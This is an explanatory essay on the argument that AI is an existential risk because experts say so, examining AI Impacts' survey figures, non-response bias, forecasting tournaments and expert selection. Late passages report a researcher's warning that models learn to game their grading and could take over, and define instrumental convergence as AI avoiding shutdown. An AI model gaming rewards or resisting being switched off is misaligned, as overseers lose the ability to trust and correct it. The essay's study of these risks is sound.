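# The argument for AI existential risk from expert opinion

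## What the argument says

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People who believe that artificial intelligence poses such a risk usually describe how the disaster would happen. For example, AI systems might pursue their own goals at human expense, or AI might help someone build a weapon that nobody can defend against. The argument from expert opinion is that many people who know the subject well think there is a real chance of disaster, so everyone else should take that chance seriously too. It does not describe how the disaster would happen. Much of its appeal is that people can follow it without knowing any computer science.

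AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, gives a short statement of the argument. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started the group in 2014, and it studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. It is an interested party. It describes itself as part of the effective altruism community (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), and it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about extinction from AI. It also runs the survey it cites as evidence for the argument, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which questions researchers who have published at leading AI venues. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to read the wording closely.

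On 13 August 2024 the group's blog published a list by Grace and a guest author, Nathan Young, who writes about forecasting. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives a few premises for each argument, one or more "selected counterarguments" and, in most cases, the names of people who have discussed it favourably. The argument from expert opinion comes tenth and is the only one without a link to a longer page, so the few lines on the blog are the full statement of it.

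The first premise is that the people best placed to judge the extent of the risk are AI researchers, experts on AI risk, forecasting experts, social scientists in relevant fields and "some others". The second is that the median member of such a group often gives "substantial credence (e.g. 0.4% to 5%)" to AI wiping out humanity or leaving it comparably powerless. The only counterargument given is that most of these groups have never shown that they are good at forecasting, and none, as far as Grace and Young know, has shown any skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. A chart below the counterargument shows 800 randomly selected answers from the 2023 ESPAI.

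A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone with a 5% credence in extinction thinks it about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of twenty. The median member of a group is the person whose answer is in the middle when the answers are sorted by size. The median doesn't show how far apart the answers are. Five people who answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90% have a median of 5%, and so do five people who all answer 5%. The second premise therefore doesn't imply a consensus, since it could be true even if the experts disagreed sharply.

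The counterargument has two halves, probably because the forecasting experts include superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions whose answers arrive within a year or two. Their demonstrated skill is presumably why Grace and Young write "most of these groups" and not "all". The second half still applies to them, since a good record on next year's elections is different from a good record on the next fifty years.

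The figures differ between copies. The blog post has "0.4% to 5%". The post is a snapshot of a wiki page, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, and the stored version of that page has only "5%". It's tempting to read a change of mind into this, but the page's history gives no support for one. On 15 August 2024 Young restored the wiki page to a revision from 13 August, and the revision log that AI Impacts keeps has "5%" in the entry both before and after he did so. Anybody who quotes the argument should still notice the gap, because 0.4% is one chance in 250 and 5% is one in 20. (The lower figure is close to what superforecasters gave in a 2022 tournament, the higher one to what AI researchers gave in the ESPAI.)

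### The missing step

The first premise is about who the good judges are, and the second is about what they think. The entry doesn't state a conclusion about what anyone else should believe. This may be just a matter of style, since two other entries on the list, on how AI may intensify harmful competition and on the size of AI's effects, also lack a conclusion. The omission matters more here because the missing conclusion is the contentious part of the argument.

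For an hour at most on 15 August, the wiki page had a picture of a machine learning conference and a caption that ended with the question "What should our response be to the median view of these people?" Young then restored the older revision, which has the survey chart instead of the picture and does not include the question.

With an answer to that question supplied, the argument runs as follows.

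1. AI researchers, experts on AI risk, forecasting experts, relevant social scientists and some others are the people best placed to judge the existential risk from AI. (See *How to decide which experts count*.)
2. The median members of these groups frequently give a credence of something like 0.4% to 5% to human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. (See *How to check the survey numbers*.)
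3. Unstated: when the people best placed to judge a risk give it a certain credence, other people should give it a similar credence. (See *How far to defer to the experts*.)
4. So other people should give human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI a credence of something like 0.4% to 5%.

Anyone who takes step 3 is deferring, which means moving their credence towards another person's because of who that person is rather than because of that person's reasons.

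Grace and Young's counterargument is that nobody has shown that the experts can judge such questions well. This weakens step 3, the move from the experts' number to one's own, though Grace and Young never wrote that step down. It doesn't refute either premise. Premise 1 is comparative, and a group can be the best available judge of a question while still being a poor one. Premise 2 reports what people answered, so its truth doesn't depend on their skill. The objection is also fairly mild as written, since it doesn't claim that the experts have tried and failed.

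### Three conclusions it might support

Line 4 is still loose, and people could take the argument as support for quite different claims.

The most modest claim is that the risk is not negligible. This needs only a weak form of step 3, that nobody should treat a danger as close to zero when the best judges don't. AI Impacts probably had this claim in mind. Its draft wiki page *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, which Grace last edited in July 2024, has the line "Expert opinion expects non-negligible extinction risk". Even a small probability matters a lot when everyone alive is at stake. With eight billion people, a 0.4% chance of extinction means 32 million expected deaths, and a 5% chance means 400 million.

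A second, far more demanding claim is that the risk is about 5%. The reader has to adopt the experts' number, not just avoid dismissing it, and has to choose between experts, since the top of the blog's range is more than twelve times the bottom. The "e.g." in the entry suggests that Grace and Young meant the figures to illustrate the word "substantial", not to give an estimate. The July page gives a different range, 5–10% for the median machine learning researcher, across several wordings of the question.

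The premises don't support the claim that catastrophe is likely, meaning more probable than not. An expert who answers 5% believes that humanity will very probably avoid catastrophe. But a title like "AI is an existential risk" is easy to read as a prediction, and at least one reader, who commented on the AI Impacts blog post, read it that way. The reader said the list's main weakness was that it doesn't separate existential risk being possible from its being likely. The reader had voted on whether each argument made catastrophe likely, often voting no, and then noticed that an entry citing 5% "clearly isn't trying to argue that it's likely". Most disputes the reader had come across were over whether the risk is under 20% or over 50%. Those who choose the lower range see AI as a credible but unlikely threat that deserves hard work, while those who choose the higher range see catastrophe as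 nearly certain without drastic measures soon.

The complaint is fair, and it applies to all ten arguments. AI Impacts also posted *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter suggested fixing this by asking voters what probability of catastrophe they would give if they had seen only the argument they were voting on. For the argument from expert opinion, the natural answer would be a single-digit percentage or less.

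### How it differs from the other nine

The other entries are about AI and what it might do. The "second species" argument, for example, is that humans dominate other animals because of superior cognitive abilities, that AI will have abilities superior to those of humans, and that AI will therefore dominate humans. One can dispute this with facts about the world, as Grace and Young do when they point out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Attacking or defending the argument from expert opinion instead requires facts about the experts: who they are, what they answered, and how good they are at judging such questions.

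The ninth entry, on large impacts, is the closest to an exception. It also contains no scenario, only the general idea that very large changes tend to bring large risks, but it is still a claim about AI.

AI Impacts left expert opinion out of an earlier draft of its list, last edited on 18 June 2024, which has near its top the sentence "This list does not contain evidence from opinion." The July page includes it, next to large impacts, under "General evidence", a heading for considerations that don't point to any specific scenario. Both pages carry a warning that they are unfinished and may be incoherent, so little should be inferred from the change. Still, it makes sense to list opinion separately, because experts presumably arrived at their credences by thinking about mechanisms like those in the other nine entries. Someone who already finds those nine persuasive and adds expert agreement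 as a tenth reason may be counting the same considerations twice. Grace and Young warn in a footnote to the whole list that the arguments often don't rest on independent evidence.

A commenter on LessWrong, where many readers worry about AI, was surprised to find expert opinion at the bottom of the ranking. Someone replied that "AI isn't dangerous because of what experts think", and that the experts themselves had other reasons for their view. The same person added that the argument doesn't help a researcher decide what to work on. Another commenter wrote, apparently as a criticism, that it is an argument for people who aren't particularly informed about the topic, though that describes nearly everyone who has to form a view on AI risk. Another said that five years earlier one could have cited near-consensus among experts *against* the risk.

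### The same argument in reverse

People on both sides of this question were appealing to experts well before 2024. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) begins its answer to "Should we be worried?" with "Let's start with expert opinion", then cites a survey of the world's most cited AI scientists. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, used experts for the opposite purpose in *No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, published in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016.

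Etzioni was arguing against Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had brought the danger to wide attention. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows, on Etzioni's behalf, when "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 replied. The question used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. The subtitle of Etzioni's article called the respondents "the people who should really know". He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so could count 92.5% of them as agreeing with him.

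That phrase restates premise 1, and the rest of the argument has the same form, concluding that the reader should see no threat because the people best placed to judge see none. The weak point is Etzioni's version of premise 2. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had asked his respondents when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell had taken the survey himself, and he was worried even though he had chosen "more than 25 years". That category was also very wide. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduces a comment from Etzioni's article in which a respondent puts superintelligence "centuries" away, and that respondent presumably chose the same answer as Russell.

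Dafoe and Russell countered this with a survey Bostrom had cited, of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. That survey did at least include a question about harm, but the 15% combines two answers, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", so it isn't a figure for existential risk either. The result is still evidence against the idea that nearly all experts in those years dismissed the danger. In a response printed under the article, Etzioni maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and said his survey had supplied some.

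So anyone who accepts the argument when the experts are worried has to accept it when they aren't, and the dispute is then about what the experts were asked and how they answered. A more recent case has the same difficulty as Etzioni's. Ananya Karanam, of University College London, describes a survey in which her team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?", and reports "a very different story" from the headlines about existential threats. The answers show what worries those researchers most, but not how probable they think extinction is, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about a likelier, more immediate problem.

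## How to check the survey numbers

People who defend the second premise, that the median expert gives substantial credence to disaster, usually cite the 2023 ESPAI and its median of 5%. Such surveys support a loose form of the premise, since the median AI researcher who answers them gives a probability of a few percent. They give much less support to the popular claim that experts see a 5% chance of AI killing everyone.

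### What AI Impacts asked

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). About 18,500 of these researchers had working email addresses, and 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, and respondents got $50 each, because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate substantially. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

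Every respondent was asked about the long-run impact on humanity of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in the general version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in a narrower one. The third version was the general one with a time limit, "within the next 100 years". The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The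 sample sizes and the last column come from Grace and colleagues.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of HLMI "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

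Ninety-five percent of respondents answered one of the three direct questions about extinction, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Some critics have inferred from the small samples in the last two rows that most respondents skipped these questions, and Grace wrote the *FAQ* in October 2025 to answer such complaints.

The median for "extremely bad" was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Because many people answer in round numbers, the median can stay at 5% even when opinion changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022.

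AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. On 30 July 2025, Grace replied to a request for newer figures in AlexChalk's forum thread, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), saying that the results "should be out soon". In June 2026 the FAQ still listed them as "coming soon".

### Two answers that don't fit together

The median answer to the loss-of-control question is twice the median answer to the general question. But the general question covers any human extinction caused by AI advances, which includes extinction from failing to control AI as well as, for example, extinction in a war fought with weapons that AI designed. A person with coherent beliefs therefore can't give the loss-of-control outcome a higher probability than the general one. If nobody in a group does, the group's median can't be higher for loss of control either.

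Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. It is unlikely that random assignment happened to put the more worried researchers in the loss-of-control group, because the groups had 661 and 1,321 people, and the 2022 survey produced the same two medians from groups of about 150. A framing effect, in which a question's wording rather than its content changes the answers, is much more likely. People often find a specific story more believable than a vaguer one that includes it (psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy), and "human inability to control" gives respondents the start of a specific story. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking what would happen *if* humans couldn't control AI.

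The question format also seems to affect the answers. Respondents gave the worst outcome a mean of 9% when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, but a random half of the same people gave a mean of 16.2% when they got the general question directly. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two questions describe slightly different outcomes. Still, people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may leave less for the last one.

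If a change in wording that should have lowered the experts' answer can double it instead, nothing important should depend on whether their number is 5% or 10%. This doesn't mean the real number is close to zero, because raising the lower answer would make the two answers consistent just as well as lowering the higher one.

### Extinction, or something like it

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as all making much the same claim, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts did not ask any respondents for that probability. Of its four questions that mention extinction, three combine it with disempowerment, and the fourth gives it only as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

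Grace lists this among the survey's real limitations. She thinks there is some evidence that extinction makes up a small part of the total, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes and AI researchers, in her experience, commonly express more concern about other problems. The wording is about right for existential risk as a whole, but the survey has no figure for everyone dying, so its results can't be used to calculate expected deaths, such as the 400 million that follow from a 5% chance of extinction.

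Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the questions are about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Respondents may have had in mind a rogue AI, an engineered plague or a permanent dictatorship, and the answers combine all of these, so they are a poor guide to what to prevent. They are still meaningful, because people can estimate their chance of dying before 70 without naming a cause.

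### The people who didn't answer

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, even a small difference in opinion between the two groups could move the median.

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 42% gave it less. If the whole population of researchers were evenly split, the more worried half must have been about 1.4 times (0.58/0.42) as likely to respond to produce these results. With an overall response rate of 15%, that means about 17% of the more worried half responded, compared with about 13% of the other half. If the gap was wider, the population's median is below 5%.

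Response rates often differ this much between groups. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. These differences probably have little effect on the results, because industry and academic researchers had the same median on the direct questions, and women, who expected less extreme outcomes, were only about one in ten of the people invited. A similar difference between people who take the risk seriously and people who don't would be more worrying, and public information can't show whether there is one.

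The gap in response rates would have to be wider for the median among everyone invited to be zero. At least 64% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability above zero, so people who would give such an answer would have to have been at least 1.8 times as likely to respond as everyone else (0.64/0.36).

Grace's best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which meant at most that the topic had come up in conversation a few times. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. (Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%.) People who work on AI safety probably are keener to take part, and a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. But the median is still 5% without them,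 so they can't be the reason for it.

This reply convincingly addresses the worry that enthusiasts are overrepresented, but it is weaker on missing sceptics. A researcher who thinks the whole subject is silly has probably given it little thought, and if such people don't answer the survey, the median among respondents who have thought little about the subject is also too high. The reply is also slightly awkward because it relies on the respondents who have considered the question least.

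At least one prominent sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, declined to take part after reading the questions. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". It's hard to say how many others stayed away for the same reason. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

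In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Twelve replied, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting to draw attention to long-term risks. Grace writes that this informal poll suggests opinion could account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks that unlikely. If all of that 10% would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents are like the respondents, the share at 5% or more falls from 58% to about 53%, and the median doesn't change. If the true proportion is two in twelve, the share falls to just under half, but twelve replies are too few to show which figure is closer.

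Respondents dropping out is a smaller problem, at least in 2023, when 95% finished the survey. Grace calculated that the median would still be 5% if everyone who left or skipped the question had been among the least worried. This reassurance doesn't apply to the 2022 survey, which only 73% finished.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people who get less email. She's right that senior researchers respond less often, since authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invited author. But 59% of those who did take part gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, almost the same as the overall share. The share dropped below half only among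 people with 20 or more years in their field, where it was 48%. Mitchell also pointed out that the six venues exclude the main conferences on AI ethics, so the survey can't show what those researchers think.

One known response bias probably lowers the survey's median. Researchers from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and respondents who had studied in Asia gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 10%, which is higher than the overall median.

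### Loaded questions and interested funders

Dietterich also objected that some questions tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. The overall-impact question does this, but the medians are no lower for the three direct questions, which don't make that assumption.

He also argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. Grace replied to Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern. She notes in the FAQ that half the respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. Neither point rules out an effect on the answers. Measuring that effect would require comparing these answers with those of people who were introduced to the subject more neutrally.

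The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Some researchers told Scientific American that this may have influenced the surveys' framing. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anybody. She adds that it would be weird to spend $100,000 paying respondents in order to reduce bias and then reintroduce it.

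A sceptic doesn't have to accept Grace's account of her own motives. It is more reassuring that she and her colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, published the questions and the anonymised answers, and have kept nearly the same wording since 2016. These steps make the results hard to manipulate, but they don't correct any slant in the original choice of questions.

### Whether 5% means 5%

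People who rarely deal in small probabilities may also write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". Evidence for this comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), which Grace and colleagues discuss. The participants were college graduates, not AI researchers. Some of them saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of participants who were asked an ordinary question. A full six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

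Grace doubts that this explains the ESPAI result. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would put 0% or 1%, so it's hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and these can't all stand for tiny estimates. She knows of no other experiment that has found such an effect. Even if the effect is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate, because a list of freak accidents might lower people's estimates for no good reason.

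Her first two points are convincing against the extreme version, in which researchers' true beliefs are a millionth of what they wrote. They are weaker against a milder version, in which people write 5% to mean "small but not nothing" and a more careful estimate would be 1% or 2%. Grace also argues that respondents who have thought hard about the subject give somewhat higher numbers. But worried people are more likely to think hard about it, as she and her colleagues acknowledge elsewhere. AI Impacts already assigns question versions at random, so it could test directly whether the format affects the answers by giving some researchers the "1 in X" format.

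### What other surveys found

The closest comparison is a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise. It went to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (20%) took part. They considered the same five outcomes of HLMI, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Similar researchers answering much the same question gave 5% in both 2016 and 2022, so this evidence supports an estimate about as precise as "a few percent".

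Other surveys are harder to compare because their respondents didn't give probabilities. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in computational linguistics, and 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part. Of these, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The other 64% disagreed, but someone who gives such a catastrophe a 3% chance could reasonably answer either way.

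In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab found that 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI will end up. That fits the 2023 ESPAI, in which 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome.

The survey most often set against the ESPAI is a University College London survey in which researchers named their biggest worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, and 1% named disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how uncertain and divided researchers are.

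Grace counters that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for hers. That comparison is a little unfair, because her figure includes everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% includes only the 4,260 people whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. Counting completed surveys in both cases gives about 14% for hers and 5% for the London survey.

The two results don't conflict. When AI Impacts asked its respondents how much concern various AI scenarios deserve, 86% said the spread of false information deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern, a higher share than for any other scenario. Misinformation was also among the most common worries in the London survey, at 9%, well ahead of existential risk.

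## How to decide which experts count

Several groups are best placed to judge the risk, according to the argument's first premise. Their median estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, so the result depends largely on which group is chosen.

### Tests a non-expert can use

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how someone who can't follow a technical dispute could have good reason to trust one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and standing among their peers, their interests and biases, and their track records.

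Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson has about who is an expert, because a layperson can check them. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, in April 2130. Only someone with training can say now whether it will happen, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see whether it does. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't.

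Forecasts of extinction can't build up a record like this. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, that will barely separate the forecasters. Survival would favour someone who gave extinction a 0.4% chance over someone who gave it 5% by a factor of only 1.05 (0.996/0.95).

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed a related test in 2009. Kahneman was known for documenting errors in human judgement, and Klein for studying people such as fire commanders, whose quick judgements are often good. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment has regular patterns and the expert has learned them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A burning building shows signs before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. Nobody has had this kind of practice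 at predicting whether AI will cause extinction. The test applies only to intuition, not to conclusions someone has reasoned through. But an ESPAI respondent who spent 16 minutes on the whole survey was probably giving an intuition.

Counting the experts who agree is also less useful when they haven't judged independently. Suppose experts are twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. One expert's belief then doubles the odds that the claim is true, and two independent experts' beliefs quadruple them. If the second expert copies the first, the odds only double. Goldman shows that even if she doesn't always copy him, her agreement adds no evidence whenever she is just as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right. In a small field where people read the same books and attend the same meetings, fifty worried experts may provide far less evidence than fifty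 independent ones would.

As for interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company funding. In AI, people who build it for a living have a reason to think it is acceptable to build, while AI safety organisations raise money by pointing to the danger. A reader who dismissed everyone with an interest would have few experts left.

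### Four groups in one tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute put several of the candidate groups through the same exercise, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 169 people, about half superforecasters and the rest subject experts, forecast catastrophic risks. They worked alone at first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

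Grace and colleagues give the medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Unlike the ESPAI questions, this one leaves out disempowerment.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

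The tournament's groups were small (only 15 people were general existential risk experts), so the medians are rough. The interval for the AI experts is too wide to tell whether they were more worried than the specialists in nuclear war and pandemics. The gap between superforecasters and general existential risk experts is much clearer.

Months of debate did little to close the gap. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, reported in 2023 that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. If one side had merely lacked facts the other had, debate should have brought them closer. They probably disagree about something harder to convey, such as how far to trust an argument about an unprecedented event. That makes it hard to favor one group on the grounds that it knows more.

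The superforecasters' record of accuracy is a serious point in their favour, but it is weak evidence that they can estimate very small probabilities well. If a hundred unrelated events each had a 3% chance of happening, about three would happen, while at 0.4% each, probably none would. So it takes about a hundred resolved questions about rare events to tell a forecaster who is right to say 0.4% from one who should have said 3%, and few people have a record that long for disasters of any kind.

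### People who joined because they were worried

AI safety specialists give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people attending that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey and agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and other causes, though AI presumably accounts for most of the total. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

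AI safety researchers have probably thought about existential risk from AI for longer than almost anyone in the ESPAI or the XPT. But a person's view of the danger helps decide whether they join the field, whereas someone can become a seismologist whatever they think about the chance of a major earthquake next year. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments about AI, 900 of them conclude that the risk is about 1%, and 100 conclude that it is 25%. If only those 100 go on to work in AI safety, a survey of the field will have a median of 25%, although the median among everyone who studied the arguments was 1%.

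The choice of whom to invite also filtered the sample. One critic of the survey guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and complained that attendees had received memos by some of the field's most central people before they were polled. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, but agreed that the guest list leaned towards one cluster of views.

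None of this shows that 25% is too high. People may be worried because they have understood something others have missed, and selection would produce the same survey result either way. AI researchers are also selected, probably in the other direction, since a person who expects AI to kill everyone has a strong reason not to work on making it more capable.

Prominent insiders sometimes go further than the surveys. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts and pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), his worry is that training rewards models for high scores and not for actually helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Christiano is about as well informed as anyone outside the leading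 companies could hope to consult, and a reader should take him seriously as one witness. But nobody chose him at random. People with alarming views make better headlines than people who think the risk is 1%, so a collection of such statements says very little about how common the views are. His reasons are more useful than his status, because other people can examine them. (His forecast will also be hard to score, since "high risk" isn't a number and a takeover is not the same as extinction.)

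### What AI researchers know about the question

AI researchers know the technology, but many who answered the ESPAI weren't experts on the risk. Grace and colleagues report that only 10.3% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 7.6% had thought that much about when such machines might arrive.

Severin Field tested this more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic part of the case that AI could be dangerous. It is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The participants who were least concerned about safety were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning about the concepts may have made people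 more concerned, or people who were already concerned may have been more likely to learn about them. The same uncertainty applies to the ESPAI respondents who had thought hardest about the subject.

Each side can therefore accuse the other of ignorance. In the 2023 ESPAI, 55% of those asked said that concerns about future risks from AI are due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. A safety specialist could answer that most of these researchers have never looked closely at the arguments they are dismissing. Both complaints may be fair, because judging the risk takes knowledge of how AI systems work and of how they might cause a disaster, and few people know a lot about both.

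### Two answers about timing

A better test of the ESPAI respondents is how they forecast AI progress, which is much closer to their work than extinction is. In 2023, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but it reached 50% for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, only in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task, as HLMI requires, should be able to do every job, or be close to it. The respondents even expected HLMI to arrive before machines could replace AI researchers.

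Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap of nearly 70 years. Differences between the questions might explain some of it. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the labour question came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

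The format of the question also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable HLMI was within a given number of years. HLMI reached a 50% probability after 17 years in the first half's answers and after 34 years in the second half's. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers. The median respondent in one half thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent in the other half gave it a 30% chance over the same period.

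The average of many poor guesses can be quite good if the errors differ from person to person and cancel out, and people sometimes defend surveys like this on that basis. But averaging doesn't help when the question pushes everyone the same way, even with more than 800 people in each half, as there were here.

Adamczewski suggests pooling the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter giving it more than 60%. Adamczewski also found that the earlier date, for HLMI, has had far more publicity than the later date, for occupations.

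### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post from early 2023, found that the researchers surveyed had expected nine of the survey's milestones to be reached by then, and ten had been. A commenter argued that this accuracy was luck, because respondents to the 2022 survey estimated about five years for several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and for at least one that AI had already reached before the survey.

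A more dramatic case is a question AI Impacts added in 2023 about when an AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". The task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. In the January 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point 27 years away, in 2050.

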